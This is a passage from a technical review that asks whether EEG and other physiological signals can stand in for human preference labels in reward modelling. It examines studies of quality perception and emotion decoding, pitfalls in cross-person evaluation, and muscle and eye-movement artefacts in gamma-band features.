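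Scholler and colleagues fitted a classifier to each person and measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen clip with a change higher than a randomly chosen clip without one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For changes the person had reported, the AUC was close to 1 in most people at the strongest compression, and mostly 0.8 to 0.9 for subtler changes. These are strong results for single trials of EEG.

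They also tested the classifiers on changes that people had missed. The AUC was around 0.65 for three of the nine participants and no better than chance for the others. Those three may have seen something faintly and answered cautiously, or their brains may have registered the change without their being aware of it.

The P300 shows that the viewer noticed something happen. Scholler and colleagues say they measured the perception of a change in quality, and that measuring quality itself would be a further step. In a real film, every cut to a new scene might also produce a P300, and they suggest calibrating the decoder on each viewer's response to cuts. A still picture from a generator gives a decoder less information, because its flaws, such as a fox's fifth leg, are there from the start and there is no moment when its quality drops.

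Laura Acqualagna and colleagues made the defect flicker instead, in an experiment described in *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* (Blankertz, Acqualagna and colleagues, 2016). They alternated six grey textures with compressed copies of themselves, switching every third of a second. The visual cortex responds in the same rhythm with a steady-state visual evoked potential, which grows with the visible difference between the two pictures. The average AUC was 0.84 at the strongest compression but stayed at chance at the three weakest levels, which the researchers had chosen to be invisible. So this experiment gave no sign that EEG can detect flaws the viewer cannot see. The method does collect trials much faster than waiting for a P300.

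Above the visibility threshold, the AUC rose steadily with compression and followed the mean opinion scores in every participant. In *Assessing Perceived Image Quality Using Steady-State Visual Evoked Potentials and Spatio-Spectral Decomposition*, Bosse, Acqualagna and colleagues (2018) used a better method to extract the response and found a correlation of −0.93 between its strength and mean opinion scores. The correlation is negative because a stronger response goes with a worse rating.

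The opinion scores fell as compression increased, so anything that measured compression would correlate strongly with them. Even a correlation of that size is therefore weak evidence that decoding could replace asking people. A mean opinion score also averages out the disagreements between viewers, and a test of whether a decoder detects opinion needs those disagreements.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) raise a related objection in *Neural mechanisms of visual quality perception and adaptability in the visual pathway*. Many EEG experiments show people a clean original along with the degraded version, so the response may reflect the difference between the two rather than the quality of either. The flickering textures are an extreme case. The researchers therefore used functional magnetic resonance imaging to scan 14 people looking at photographs with naturally occurring flaws and no originals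 for comparison. Within any one visual region, the patterns of activity grouped the photographs by what they showed, especially faces, but not by quality. Quality appeared only in how activity in different regions was related. The low-quality photographs were so poor that their content was hard to make out, so this signal may largely reflect the effort of recognising things, which would limit its use for comparing two sharp pictures.

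### Speech and music

Studies of sound face the same difficulty. Anne Porbadnigk and colleagues were the first to assess audio quality from EEG. Blankertz and colleagues report that listeners' brain signals changed detectably even when the degradation was too slight to hear. According to Moon and Lee's survey, Antons and colleagues tested ten listeners and detected artefacts in speech with a balanced accuracy of over 90%, using decoders trained on the same listener. Slight degradations delayed the P300, and strong ones made it larger.

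It isn't obvious how a reward model should treat a flaw that nobody hears. If the designer can't hear any difference between two recordings, she presumably has no preference, and a label that records one would teach the model something false. However, *A Systematic Review for Cognitive State-Based QoE/UX Evaluation* mentions signs of greater fatigue or drowsiness when quality is lower, so small flaws might still matter to someone who listens for hours. Testing this would require long sessions and asking listeners afterward how tired they are.

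Mehta and Kliewer (2015), in *An Information Theoretic Approach Towards Assessing Perceptual Audio Quality using EEG*, treated the listener as a communication channel, with the quality of the music as input and the EEG as output. Twenty-eight people listened passively to 30-second sequences whose quality kept changing. Mehta and Kliewer then calculated the mutual information between input and output, which measures, in bits, how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. With two equally likely quality levels, it can be at most one bit.

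The approach needs no assumption about which brain response matters. However, the analysis compared only the best quality with the worst, and the worst was very bad. One version kept no frequencies above 1.1 kHz, making it considerably more muffled than an old telephone line. The input was also the physical quality level, so the result describes how much information the EEG contains about the sound, regardless of whether the listener liked it.

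Gupta's doctoral thesis on synthetic speech, *Physiology-based Quality-of-Experience Assessment for Next Generation Multimedia Technologies* (2016), contains the most useful comparison for reward modelling. Gupta added information about the listener to a model that predicted listeners' quality ratings from technical properties of the speech. EEG features improved the model by up to 14.5%, a measure of blood oxygen in the brain by up to 10.6%, and heart rate by up to 4%. All three together improved it by up to 18.4%. When Gupta instead added listeners' own reports of their state, the model improved by up to 26.3%.

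The signals added information beyond the technical measurements, which most studies in this area don't check for, but asking people added more. Part of that advantage may be artificial, since someone in a good mood may give high marks on every scale. Even so, a developer who can ask a listener one extra question has little reason to use an electrode cap.

### Virtual reality and the limits of shared responses

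*Physiological Signal-Driven QoE Optimization for Wireless Virtual Reality Transmission* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer than the earlier quality studies to turning such signals into a reward. Nineteen people watched 29 virtual-reality videos whose resolution changed every eight seconds, and pressed a button whenever they noticed a change. Drops in resolution produced a larger brain response than improvements did, about 200 milliseconds after the change. A classifier distinguished drops from improvements with an average AUC of 0.74 using a single EEG electrode at the back of the head, and 0.78 using skin conductance.

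The button press is a weakness because the EEG classifier used the first second after each change, when many people would have been preparing to press or already pressing. If they reacted faster to drops in quality than to improvements, the classifier could have picked up the timing of the movement. For this reason, Scholler and colleagues had people wait until the end of the clip to respond. Wu and colleagues' description of their classifiers also doesn't mention holding out any people for testing.

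They then used reinforcement learning to train software that chooses the resolution for each viewer, with a reward that penalises drops in resolution, especially large ones. The software runs without sensors, because the physiological experiment served only to shape the penalty. In simulations it raised resolution by 88.7% over a baseline, but this doesn't show whether viewers liked the result. Using physiological data to shape the reward and then running without sensors makes sense, and resembles how a reward model is used, though a penalty this simple could probably have come from a questionnaire.

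Better data may help with the timing problem. In the *RCQoEA-360VR* dataset (Vijayakumar, Xue and colleagues, 2025), people rate 360-degree video continuously while sensors record their bodily signals, so each stretch of signal is paired with a rating made at roughly the same moment. However, rating requires attention and movement, which also affect the signals.

Some recent results on decoding video from EEG look much more encouraging for use on new people. In *NEED* (Huang and colleagues, 2025), classification on unseen people kept 93.7% of its within-person performance, so if accuracy were 60% within a person, it would be about 56% on a new one. But the system recovers what the video showed rather than its perceived quality. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2025) is more cautious even about recovering content. Its trained encoder distinguished unseen videos better than an untrained one, but across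 people the gain was only 1.4 percentage points.

The content of a video may be easier to decode across people than their opinion of it. *Temporal Contrastive Alignment of EEG and Naturalistic Video Only Beats Linear Decoding* (2026) compares two ways of matching 30-second stretches of video to EEG. When the researchers averaged a group's EEG, a simple measure of motion in the picture was enough for about 90% accuracy, including on videos left out of training. The match was considerably weaker with one person's EEG, because the response to the video is small compared with the rest of the signal.

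Averaging over a group removes noise, but also anything particular to one viewer, including opinions the others do not share. *QoE evaluation for VR with vibrotactile feedback* (2026) proposes a quality measure based on the spatial information that users' brain signals have in common. Such a measure may well suit an engineer who wants to know whether most people find a vibration pleasant. For a reward model, it could replace a mean opinion score, but it could not show that one annotator prefers a picture everyone else rejected.

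### Faces that no longer look artificial

Image generators now make faces that people often cannot tell from photographs. In an experiment by Proverbio and Dosaikina (2026), the brain still seems to have responded differently to the two. *Artificial faces*, the University of Milano-Bicocca's summary of the work, reports that the brain recognises generated faces when conscious perception fails. If this holds up, EEG contains information about generated pictures that people's clicks do not provide.

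The information may not be about preference. Proverbio and Dosaikina cite reports that people sometimes find synthetic faces more trustworthy or more appealing than real ones, so rewarding a generator for evoking "real face" responses in viewers' brains might train it away from the faces people like. Generated faces may also differ from photographs in smoothness or symmetry, and the brain could respond to these differences without judging whether a face is real.

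Realness and appeal are hard to separate in experiments, too. Bagdasarian, Hilsmann and colleagues (2020) showed people faces ranging from computer renderings to photographs, five times a second. The strength of the steady-state response had an absolute correlation of 0.83 with the viewers' ratings. Those ratings covered realness, appeal, familiarity, reassurance and attractiveness, several of which are likely to rise together as the faces go from crude renderings to photographs.

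NeuroHum, a project of Germany's Max Planck and Fraunhofer societies, has a design that could separate a person's judgement of a picture from the picture's visual properties. The researchers first look for generated faces that people call real about half the time, then record EEG while showing such faces thousands of times, asking for an answer on one trial in eight. If a person calls the same picture real on one trial and fake on another, a decoder that predicts the answer cannot be relying on brightness, smoothness or any other property of the picture. The same idea would work for preference if people were shown pairs of pictures between which they keep changing their mind. The plan calls for as few as two participants, for about four and a half hours each, so the study can show whether a judgement can be decoded within one person, but it can hardly show whether a decoder would work on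 anyone else.

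## Decoding emotion from EEG across people

Most studies of perceived quality recorded a single small group of people. Emotion research has larger public datasets, which hundreds of papers have reused, so it offers better evidence on whether a decoder works on new people. Using emotion to train reward models raises a separate problem, because people do not always prefer what makes them feel good.

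### From a film clip to a predicted emotion

In a typical experiment, a participant watches a short emotional film clip, rates how it made them feel, rests, and moves on to the next clip. Other experiments use songs, music videos, pictures or smells. Software filters the EEG, removes the signals caused by eye movements, and cuts each recording into windows, often only one second long.

For each electrode and window, the software computes the power in each frequency band, usually from delta to gamma. Many studies convert this power into differential entropy,

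DE = ½ ln(2πe·σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the signal in that band. The variance of a filtered EEG signal is practically the same as its power, so differential entropy is half the logarithm of the power plus a constant. Doubling the power always adds 0.35, whether the signal was weak or strong, which stops a few very strong signals from dominating. With 62 electrodes and five bands, each second of EEG becomes 310 numbers.

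A classifier learns to predict an emotion from these numbers. A support vector machine fits a boundary between, say, positive and negative windows. A graph neural network treats the electrodes as connected points and learns which connections matter. Other networks learn features directly from the voltage instead of using band powers. Some methods, such as CLISA, first train a network to produce similar representations when different people watch the same clip. This should help the decoder work on new people, but it may also teach the network to recognise the clip.

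### Whose emotion the label describes

Participants in DEAP rated every music video from 1 to 9 for valence, arousal, dominance (how much in control they felt), liking and familiarity. The same video can therefore have a high valence label for one viewer and a low one for another.

In SEED, 15 people watched 15 film clips of about four minutes each, and watched them again on other days. They reported their feelings after each clip. But according to Kukhilava, Tsmindashvili and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition*, the labels are the categories the researchers had assigned to the clips (positive, neutral or negative), so a comedy is labeled "positive" even for a participant it bored. *Physiological Prior-Driven Label Enhancement for Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition* (2026) wrongly describes the SEED labels as each participant's own report.

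*A Large Finer-grained Affective Computing EEG Dataset* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes FACED, a dataset in which 123 people watched 28 clips chosen to evoke amusement, inspiration, joy, tenderness, anger, fear, disgust, sadness or no particular emotion. Everyone then rated 12 aspects of the experience, including valence and liking. The usual classification task is to predict the intended emotion, without using these ratings. On average the clips evoked what the researchers intended, so the intended emotions describe the group well. But they leave out the disagreements between viewers, which a preference label has to capture.

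With ratings, researchers must decide where "low" ends and "high" begins. Kukhilava and colleagues found seven different rules for doing this with DEAP. A decoder that always answers "high" is right 56.5% of the time if valence counts as high above 5, and 72.2% of the time if the boundary is 4.

### Known people and new people

*Sneaky emotions* (Moreno-Alcayde, Traver and Leiva, 2023) lists published accuracies from about 67% to over 99% for telling high from low valence in DEAP. The studies differ in their networks, features, data splits and boundaries between high and low valence, so the list is little help in judging which decoder is best. For nearly a fifth of the experiments that Kukhilava and colleagues reviewed, the papers gave too little detail to tell how the data had been split.

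Benchmarks that run many decoders under the same rules are more informative. *LibEER* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 17 neural networks on six datasets, keeping all windows of a trial together and using separate validation data to decide when to stop training. The table shows the accuracy of DGCNN, the graph network that did best overall on people it was trained on. SEED-IV is a four-emotion dataset related to SEED, and MAHNOB-HCI is another dataset that uses film clips and viewers' own ratings.

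| Dataset and label | Classes | Known person, new clips | New people, familiar clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEED, intended emotion | 3 | 82.6% | 60.9% |
| SEED-IV, intended emotion | 4 | 52.4% | 42.5% |
| MAHNOB-HCI, rated valence | 2 | 67.8% | 63.2% |
| DEAP, rated valence | 2 | 56.1% | 49.9% |

Accuracy fell on new people in all four datasets, even though the training data included the same clips. On DEAP it fell to chance, and none of the 17 networks exceeded 58%.

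The benchmark's new-person figures for SEED are less certain than they look, because splitting people 60/20/20 into training, validation and test sets leaves only three to test on. Kukhilava and colleagues tested four networks on every person in turn and compared them with a baseline that always gives the most common answer. The networks scored 46% to 55% on SEED, against 34% for the baseline. They scored 51% to 53% on DEAP valence, against 57%, and 53% to 57% on MAHNOB-HCI valence, against 55%. Decoders clearly transfer to new people on SEED, but there is little sign that they do on DEAP and MAHNOB-HCI, where the label is the viewer's own rating.

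Stricter testing can greatly reduce a decoder's measured accuracy. The network NSAL-DGAT had a published accuracy of 95.7% on new people in SEED. Liu and colleagues got 90.2% when they followed the published set-up, and 64.4% under their common rules. Part of the drop may come from the smaller training set under the common rules, which had nine people instead of fourteen. The published set-up also had no validation set, so the 90.2% is the best score the network reached on the test person at any point in training.

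FACED is large enough to give steadier averages. Using a support vector machine, Chen and colleagues distinguished positive from negative clips with 78.8% accuracy in people the decoder was trained on and 69.3% in new people. With all nine emotion categories, where guessing gives about 11%, accuracy was 51.1% in known people and 35.2% in new people. CLISA raised the accuracy in new people to 42.4%. The results for known people are probably inflated, because the researchers trained on 90% of each clip and tested on the other 10%. Participants also watched positive and negative clips in separate blocks of four, so slow drift in the signal could help a decoder on a known person. Because the order of the blocks was random, drift could not help on a new person.

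Adding recordings of the test people to the training data can make a decoder look far better. In Moreno-Alcayde and colleagues' experiments on DEAP, a network performed at chance on people it had no data from, but its accuracy rose to nearly 90% as more of those people's data was added. They concluded that decoding without calibration was "essentially not possible as of today", and that a short calibration might help. It might, but their experiment exaggerates the benefit because the added windows could come from the same viewings as the test windows. A real annotator would calibrate the decoder on some outputs and then look at others.

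### New people, old clips

The highest recent scores for new people come from the SEED dataset. *Cross-domain EEG-based Emotion Recognition with Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports 88.7%, and Xu and Plataniotis cite results of 92.4% and 97.7%. These tests use people the decoder was not trained on, but the same 15 clips appear in training and testing, so a decoder can still raise its score by recognising the clip. Testing on another day does not solve this problem, because SEED repeats the clips.

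When Xu and Plataniotis held out the clips as well as the people, the two decoders they could reproduce on SEED lost about 12 points each. The largest loss was 44 points, on the nine emotions of FACED. A third decoder, MSHCL, had a published accuracy of 89.3% on SEED but reached 48.2% when they ran the released code.

Clip recognition cannot be the whole explanation, however. In the table above, DGCNN scored 82.6% when it was trained and tested on the same people but on different SEED clips. In *Beyond Reconstruction*, a network trained only to tell SEED clips apart also placed clips with the same emotion close together. So the EEG recorded during different positive clips has something in common. It could be the feeling, but clips of one category may also have a similar pace or sound, or make people smile.

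*Masked Generative-Contrastive Representation Learning for Cross-Dataset EEG-Based Emotion Recognition* (2026) found a much smaller drop in accuracy on new clips. SEED-IV and SEED-V, a version with five emotions, use different clips in each session, so the researchers could test on new people and new clips together. Their decoder's accuracy fell only from 41.5% to 40.1% on SEED-IV, and from 35.0% to 33.6% on SEED-V. Guessing gives 25% and 20%, so although the decoder had relied little on particular clips, it had not learned very much about emotion.

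Those 14 or 15 points above chance are still some of the better evidence that some emotional information carries over to new people and new material. Each prediction used one second of EEG, and combining the predictions for a whole clip might raise accuracy. Several large pretrained EEG models did worse on the same test.

Recent papers still mix different kinds of test. *STHMA* tests its network on new people watching clips from the training data in FACED, but on new clips watched by people from the training data in SEED-V. Only the FACED accuracy therefore measures how well the network works on people it was not trained on.

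A camera can also record a person's reaction, so developers need to know whether EEG is worth the extra trouble. *A Unified Framework for EEG-Video Emotion Recognition* (2026) compares EEG with videos of participants' faces, using the MDMER dataset. A model classified emotions with 24.4% accuracy from EEG alone, 25.1% from the face videos alone, and 25.4% from both. These differences are not statistically significant, so adding EEG did not detectably improve on the videos, though neither signal was much use at accuracies this low.

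### Pleasant and unpleasant smells

Films have plots, faces and soundtracks that a decoder might recognise. Smells are simpler, and people react to them quickly and often strongly. Kroupi, Vesin and Ebrahimi (2016), in *Subject-Independent Odor Pleasantness Classification Using Brain and Peripheral Signals*, recorded EEG and the heart's electrical activity in 23 people who smelled pleasant, unpleasant and neutral odours. They trained one three-class decoder on each signal and scored them with Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

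κ = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance).

The EEG decoder reached a kappa of 0.44 ± 0.14. If the three classes were equally common, this would correspond to an accuracy of about 63%, compared with 33% for guessing. Decoding from the heart signal was no better than chance.

This result is stronger than most of those for film, but the word "subject-independent" in the title calls for some caution, because the same group used it for the video decoders in the previous section without saying that it had kept each person's recordings together.

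The kinds of mistake the decoder made matter more for reward modelling. It could recognise unpleasant odours but was much worse at telling pleasant ones from neutral ones. The unpleasant odours may also have been more intense, and disgust is a strong reaction in any case. A decoder like this could flag an output that revolts people. But a developer improving a good generator mostly needs to know which of two acceptable outputs is better, which is closer to the comparison the decoder did poorly on.

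### From emotion to choice

Valence can give the wrong preference label. Someone may choose a sad film over a cheerful one and be glad of the choice. A user may be more pleased by a chatbot's flattering answer than by a correct and useful one, but choose the useful one after checking both. DEAP and FACED include separate ratings of liking, but most studies that use rated datasets predict valence and arousal. The previous section's best result for liking, 54.5% in the Lausanne video study, gives little reason to expect that liking is easier to predict.

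Consumer research tries to predict choices more directly. The introduction to *DeePay*, a study of EEG and willingness to pay, describes the underlying theory that a network of brain regions combines experience, emotion, impulse and context into one scale of value. This scale would let people compare very different things. If EEG detected that value, a decoder could predict choices without first decoding emotion.

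In *Frontal Brain Asymmetry and Willingness to Pay*, Ramsøy, Skov and colleagues (2018) recorded EEG while people looked at products, then asked them how much they would pay for each. The difference in gamma power between the left and right prefrontal areas during viewing was related to the price people named. The difference in beta power showed a weaker trend, and the difference in alpha power showed no relation.

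That is some evidence of a link between EEG and value, although gamma power has its own problems, discussed in the next section. A developer also can't infer from a significant relation how often the signal would correctly identify the preferred of two products, especially for a new person. And willingness to pay is only comparable between similar things, since most people would pay more for a dull winter coat than for their favourite chocolate.

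The missing relation with alpha is awkward, because frontal alpha asymmetry is the field's standard marker of preference. *A systematic review of the prediction of consumer preference using EEG measures* gives the usual reading: more activity on the left, and so less alpha power there, reflects approach, and more activity on the right avoidance. It defines the asymmetry as

100 × (left alpha − right alpha) / (left alpha + right alpha),

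so a positive value means less activity on the left, and hence avoidance. *The Relation Between Consumers' Frontal Alpha Asymmetry, Attitude, and Investment Decision* takes the difference between right and left instead, which reverses the sign.

*A systematic review on EEG-based neuromarketing* lists formulas with opposite signs under the same name, "valence index". If alpha power is 4 on the left and 5 on the right, and beta power is 2 on both sides, the left side is more active, which the review associates with positive valence.

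- Beta over alpha, left minus right, gives 2/4 − 2/5 = +0.10.
- Alpha over beta, right minus left, gives 5/2 − 4/2 = +0.50.
- The logarithm of alpha, left minus right, gives ln 4 − ln 5 = −0.22.

Software that treats a higher index as more pleasant would get every label backwards if it used the third formula. Comparing the labels with a few explicit ratings would catch this.

Researchers also disagree about what the asymmetry measures. The neuromarketing review treats it as an indicator of valence, while the study of investment decisions describes it as motivation towards a stimulus, whether the feeling is pleasant or not. Motivation is arguably closer to preference, but an angry person can be strongly motivated to approach something they dislike, and a user may feel drawn to keep reading an infuriating answer.

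*Effects of Emotional Stimulations on the Online Operation* describes a less favourable test. Participants controlled a brain-computer interface while they heard pleasant sounds, unpleasant sounds, noise or nothing. They rated the pleasant sounds positively and the unpleasant sounds negatively, but the asymmetry did not differ between the conditions. The researchers suspect that the sounds affected participants less because they were concentrating on the task. This is plausible, and it would be a problem for annotation too, because reading a long answer carefully also takes concentration.

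### Affect as part of a reward

Emotion can still be useful in a reward. Some outputs are meant to evoke a feeling, such as a joke that should amuse, a ghost story that should frighten, or a lullaby that should calm. The listener's reaction is part of what makes these outputs good, so a decoded emotion could supplement a rating. The software could also ask the person what was wrong if it detected strong disgust or distress.

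For general preference labels, however, two sources of error add up. Suppose that in a share q of pairs, the output that feels more pleasant is also the one the person prefers, and that a decoder picks the more pleasant output with accuracy a. If its mistakes are unrelated to whether the two agree, the accuracy of the preference label is

q·a + (1 − q)·(1 − a).

If pleasantness matches preference 75% of the time (q = 75%) and the decoder identifies pleasantness correctly 60% of the time (a = 60%), the preference label is right only 55% of the time. A perfect emotion decoder would raise that only to 75%. Where pleasantness and preference mostly conflict, as they might for flattery, a better decoder makes the label less accurate. With q = 40%, raising a from 60% to 90% lowers the label's accuracy from 48% to 42%.

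Accuracy may also be below 60% for ordinary outputs. Researchers choose film clips because they evoke emotion, and they intend the positive and negative clips to differ widely. Two competent summaries of the same report evoke hardly any emotion, and the emotional difference between them is even smaller. Kukhilava and colleagues note that even with films, an emotional response typically lasts only a few seconds, so a recording of several minutes may mostly capture a neutral state.

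Affect labels therefore make most sense for requests that name a feeling, with explicit comparisons for everything else. To use these labels, the reward model would need information about which feeling the user asked for, because fear counts in favour of a ghost story and against a lullaby. A decoder that outputs only "negative" or "aroused" also cannot distinguish a frightened listener from an annoyed one.

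## What the gamma-band findings show

Several studies of perceived quality and emotion found that the most useful EEG features lie at high frequencies. Scalp electrodes also pick up signals in this range from the muscles of the head and eyes, so a decoder that relies on gamma power may be detecting muscle activity from a smile or a glance rather than the brain's response to a picture or film. Even gamma activity from the brain may reflect the picture more than the viewer's opinion of it.

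### The case for high frequencies

In their HDR video experiment, Moon and Lee found that most of the EEG features selected for the classifiers came from the gamma band, which they defined as 30 to 47 Hz. This was true both for telling HDR from ordinary video and for predicting viewers' ratings. Earlier studies had found that gamma power rises when people pay attention to a picture. Moon and Lee infer that HDR video increases gamma activity because its stronger contrast gives viewers more visual information.

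The selection is weaker support for this than it seems. To rank the features, they scored each one by

score = |mean in class A − mean in class B| / (variance in A + variance in B).

A feature gets the same score whether its power is higher or lower during HDR video, so the ranking cannot show that HDR increased gamma activity. The formula also omits the usual square on the difference between the means, which makes the score depend on the scale of the power values. Suppose theta power averages 10 in one class and 12 in the other, with a standard deviation of 2 in both. Its score is 2/(4 + 4) = 0.25. If gamma power is a hundred times smaller but separates the classes equally well, with averages of 0.10 and 0.12 and a standard deviation of 0.02, its score is 25. Squaring the difference gives both features a score of 0.5.

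EEG power is generally much lower at high frequencies, so the formula as printed would favour gamma features even if they were no more informative than features from lower bands. The formula may be a misprint, or Moon and Lee may have put the features on a common scale first, but they don't mention doing so. Anyone reusing their public recordings could check this quickly.

The useful electrodes also differed from person to person, with no clear common pattern. Moon and Lee attribute this to individual differences in visual processing and think it partly explains why their decoders did poorly on new people. Differences in muscle tension could also produce this result. So could chance, because each person watched only eight clips.

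Zheng and Lu (2015), in *Investigating Critical Frequency Bands and Channels for EEG-Based Emotion Recognition*, found a similar advantage for high frequencies in SEED, the film dataset they introduced. They trained a neural network on nine of a person's clips and tested it on the other six. Beta and gamma features worked better than slower ones, although all five bands together did best, with 86.1% accuracy. The network gave most weight to beta and gamma power at the temples and over the front of the head. Sets of four to twelve electrodes, mostly near the temples, worked about as well as all 62. Beta and gamma power was higher during positive clips than during neutral or negative ones.

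### Muscles that never quite relax

The cortex does produce gamma activity. According to Hipp and Siegel (2013), in *Dissociating neuronal gamma-band activity from cranial and ocular muscle activity in EEG*, it reflects local interactions between excitatory and inhibitory neurons and changes with what a person is thinking about. It is hard to recognise at the scalp because muscle activity covers the entire gamma band. Muthukumaraswamy (2013), in *High-frequency brain activity and muscle artifacts in MEG/EEG*, puts muscle activity at roughly 20 to 300 Hz, so a frequency filter can't separate the two.

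Emma Whitham, Kenneth Pope and colleagues at Flinders University measured the muscles' contribution by paralysing healthy volunteers. *Managing electromyogram contamination in scalp recordings* (Pope, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure for the six people the group eventually recorded. Each received a drug that blocks signals from nerves to muscles, and needed artificial ventilation for about an hour. They did the same tasks before and during paralysis, so the second recording showed their EEG without muscle activity.

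Between 50 and 100 Hz, muscles contributed 5 to 200 times as much power as the brain over much of the scalp. The contamination began at about 20 Hz and was stronger towards the edges of the scalp. The volunteers rested their heads on a reclining chair, so neck muscles would probably contribute more in someone sitting upright at a screen.

At this ratio, a slight change in muscle tension can look like a large change in brain activity. Suppose muscles contribute 20 units of gamma power at an electrode and the brain contributes one. If the muscle contribution rises by 5%, the total rises by one unit, as it would if the brain's contribution doubled.

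Muscle activity can also contaminate EEG recordings made during mental tasks. In *Thinking activates EMG in scalp electrical recordings* (2008), Whitham and colleagues recorded 98 people doing such tasks. Scalp activity increased during the tasks. The increase did not depend on the task's difficulty, but it was larger when the task involved moving the eyes or a limb. In four other people, whom the researchers had paralysed, the tasks caused no significant change in gamma power. Four people are too few to rule out a small cortical effect, but the result suggests that muscles caused most of the increase in the others.

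*Interference of tonic muscle activity on the EEG* found that some muscles around the head stay active and contaminate the EEG even when a person is resting. In *EMG contamination of EEG*, Goncharova and colleagues had 25 adults tense their forehead or temple muscles by set amounts. A contraction at 15% of full strength was detectable near the top of the head. The temple muscles were most visible between 40 and 80 Hz, and the forehead muscles between 20 and 30 Hz.

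These are roughly the places and frequencies that Zheng and Lu found most informative about emotion. They considered the objection and gave three reasons to believe their signal came from the brain. They removed frequencies above 50 Hz, where muscle activity is often strong, and discarded badly contaminated recordings. They asked participants to keep still rather than show their feelings. Their results also agreed with earlier EEG studies of emotion.

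None of these reasons is very convincing. Zheng and Lu's gamma band, 31 to 50 Hz, is well within the frequency range of muscle activity. People smile at a comedy without being asked to, and a slight smile would not make a recording look badly contaminated. The earlier studies could have had the same problem. Zheng and Lu filmed participants' faces, so it should be possible to check whether gamma power rose when participants smiled.

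Ramsøy and colleagues found a link between willingness to pay and the left–right difference in prefrontal gamma power. A similar concern applies here, because the prefrontal electrodes sit close to the forehead muscles and a slightly lopsided frown could produce such a difference.

### Eye movements too small to notice

Even when people look steadily at one point, their eyes make tiny involuntary jumps called microsaccades. With each jump, the eye muscles produce a brief electrical spike that spreads across the scalp.

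Many researchers had reported a burst of gamma activity 200 to 300 milliseconds after a picture appeared, and had linked it to object recognition, attention, memory and consciousness. In *Transient Induced Gamma-Band Response in EEG as a Manifestation of Miniature Saccades* (2008), Yuval-Greenberg and colleagues recorded EEG and eye movements together and examined individual trials instead of averages. The timing of the burst varied slightly between trials and closely tracked the start of a microsaccade. They concluded that this burst reflected eye movements rather than rhythmic brain activity, but accepted that other methods had conclusively shown gamma rhythms in neurons.

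*Low-level and high-level modulations of fixational saccades* reports that people make fewer microsaccades just after something appears, with a minimum at about 150 milliseconds, and then many more. When researchers average the trials, the spikes that accompany this rebound are easy to mistake for a brain response to the picture. Yuval-Greenberg and Deouell (2009) call this signal a "gamma-imposter". A later neurofeedback study, *Do Miniature Eye Movements Affect Neurofeedback Training Performance?*, also found that gamma power rose after microsaccades.

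*What about microsaccades in the electroencephalogram of infants?* (Köster, 2016) adds that the activity from microsaccades is much larger than the neural gamma activity involved in recognising objects, and that it also varies with what a person is thinking. So a difference in gamma between liked and disliked pictures could come from eye movements. When the designer from the first section notices her fox's fifth leg, her eye movements may change, and a decoder could learn to detect that change, which an eye tracker would measure more directly.

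The early burst cannot explain Moon and Lee's result, because they discarded the first second of each clip. But people watching a film keep moving their eyes, and each movement adds a spike. If HDR clips showed more detail in the shadows and viewers looked around more, gamma power would rise for that reason alone.

### Comparing EEG with the viewer's face

In *Analysis of EEG Signals and Facial Expressions for Continuous Emotion Detection*, Soleymani, Asghari-Esfeden and colleagues directly tested how much of the emotional information in EEG comes from facial expressions. They used recordings from the MAHNOB-HCI dataset of 28 people watching 20 short videos, and selected the 239 of 540 viewings in which the person's face visibly showed emotion. Five annotators watched the footage of each face and moved a joystick to indicate how pleasant the person's feelings seemed from moment to moment.

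The researchers then tried to predict this valence curve from EEG power in four bands at 32 electrodes, or from points on the face tracked by software. With the same type of neural network, predictions from the face correlated 0.48 with the annotations, compared with 0.24 for predictions from EEG. Combining the two did not improve on the face alone.

The comparison favours the face because the annotators had judged valence from the face. The researchers therefore repeated it with labels that described the emotion each moment of the video should evoke. The face still did better than EEG, at 0.26 against 0.14 for valence and 0.27 against 0.16 for arousal. An earlier study by Koelstra and Patras had found that EEG did better than the face. That study used viewers' own ratings, one per video, and older face-tracking software.

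The EEG features that tracked valence were largely the ones that could be predicted from facial movement, especially around the lips. Soleymani and colleagues tested which came first using Granger causality, which checks whether one signal's past values improve predictions of another signal beyond what that other signal's own past allows. Facial movement helped predict EEG in 54% of the tests, and EEG helped predict facial movement in 28%. Muscle activity could explain even some of the 28%, because a muscle becomes electrically active slightly before the skin visibly moves.

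The study does not rule out a contribution from the brain. In a statistical model that included facial and eye movements, 81% of the gamma features were still significantly related to valence, compared with 41% to 50% in the slower bands. But the average EEG coefficient was 0.002, against 0.057 for the face, and the extra information in the EEG could have come from facial movements too subtle for the tracking software to detect, which would explain gamma's lead over the other bands.

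They also applied the trained model to the EEG of 13 people who had shown no visible expression during a wedding scene from *Love Actually*. The averaged predictions roughly followed the scene's emotional highlights. This is encouraging, but the test used only one hand-picked scene, and a group average is weak evidence of how well the model would work for a single annotator.

### What cleaning removes and leaves behind

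The usual remedy for such contamination is independent component analysis (ICA). It assumes that each electrode records a weighted sum of several sources:

x(t) = A·s(t),

where x(t) holds the voltages at all the electrodes at time t, s(t) holds the activity of the sources, and A holds the weights with which each source reaches each electrode. The software knows only x. It looks for weights that make the sources as statistically independent of each other as possible. A researcher or a classifier then decides which of the resulting components look like blinks, muscles or heartbeats, sets those to zero, and recalculates the voltages from the rest.

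This works well for blinks, which are large and reach the electrodes in the same pattern every time. Muscles are harder because there are many around the head, and each contains many fibres that fire separately. Thirty-two electrodes can yield at most 32 components, so some will contain a mixture of brain and muscle activity. Removing these mixed components discards some of the brain signal, but keeping them leaves muscle activity in the data.

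Moon and Lee placed four electrodes around the eyes and used ICA to remove blinks and eye movements. They asked viewers to move as little as possible, but describe no step for removing activity from face, jaw or neck muscles. Removing the large, slow signals from eye movements may also leave behind the brief spikes that accompany these movements.

Pope and colleagues could measure how much muscle activity ICA leaves in EEG because they had recordings of the same people under paralysis. Even with 115 usable electrodes, ICA removed most muscle activity from the beta band but left the range from 30 to 100 Hz heavily contaminated. The best alternative they tested also left that range heavily contaminated.

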